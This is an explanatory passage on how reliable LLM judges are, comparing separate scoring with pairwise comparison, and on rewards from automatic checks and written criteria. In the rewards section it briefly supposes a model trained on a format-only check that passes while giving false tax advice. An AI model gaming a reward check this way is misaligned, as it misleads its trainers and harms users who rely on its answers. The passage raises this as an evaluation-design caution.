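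Graders may be harder to distract when they score answers separately partly because scores are insensitive to differences between answers. A grader that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict, however the answers were rewritten. Tripathi and colleagues also used pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie. Graders gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. This shows that comparisons exaggerate irrelevant differences, but not that graders can detect real ones when they score answers separately, since a grader that gave every answer a 5 would also have scored these pairs correctly.

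Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices disagreed with its own majority verdict. Taking the majority of 11 trials was enough to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. When the models scored the answers separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. The study is small, and Yagubyan chose pairs whose answers were similar in quality. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9, which left little room on the scale to separate them.

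The 2026 results don't all favour scores. In the study of AI judges rating advice, comparisons were clearly more reliable on the two qualities that mattered most to the researchers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) may help reconcile some of the findings. When AI reviewers judged academic papers, their comparisons matched human scores more closely than their individual scores did. But this advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for that.

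### Rewards from checks and written criteria

Some tasks don't need people to score the answers. If a mathematical problem has a known answer, or code has to pass a set of tests, a program can give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It gives the same answer the same reward every time, whereas a human rater's scores can change with fatigue or leniency.

However, someone has to decide what to check. One of Tripathi and colleagues' prompts asks how to pay taxes, in exactly three paragraphs that include the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". A short program can verify the format, but false tax advice in the right format would also pass. Training a language model on that check would not reward it for getting the advice right. A human rater might notice this problem when reading the answer, but whoever writes an automatic check has to anticipate it.

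Written criteria can cover answers that a simple program can't check. An expert describes what a good answer should contain, and a language model scores each answer against that description. The grader is using a scale again, so its biases in using one return too. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that language models tend to prefer score options in particular positions. When a prompt contained several criteria, changing their order also changed the scores. For most models, averaging over a few random orders of the options was enough to reduce the error. But shuffling can't correct a badly chosen criterion, and the expert still has to decide in advance how much accuracy, for example, should count against clarity.
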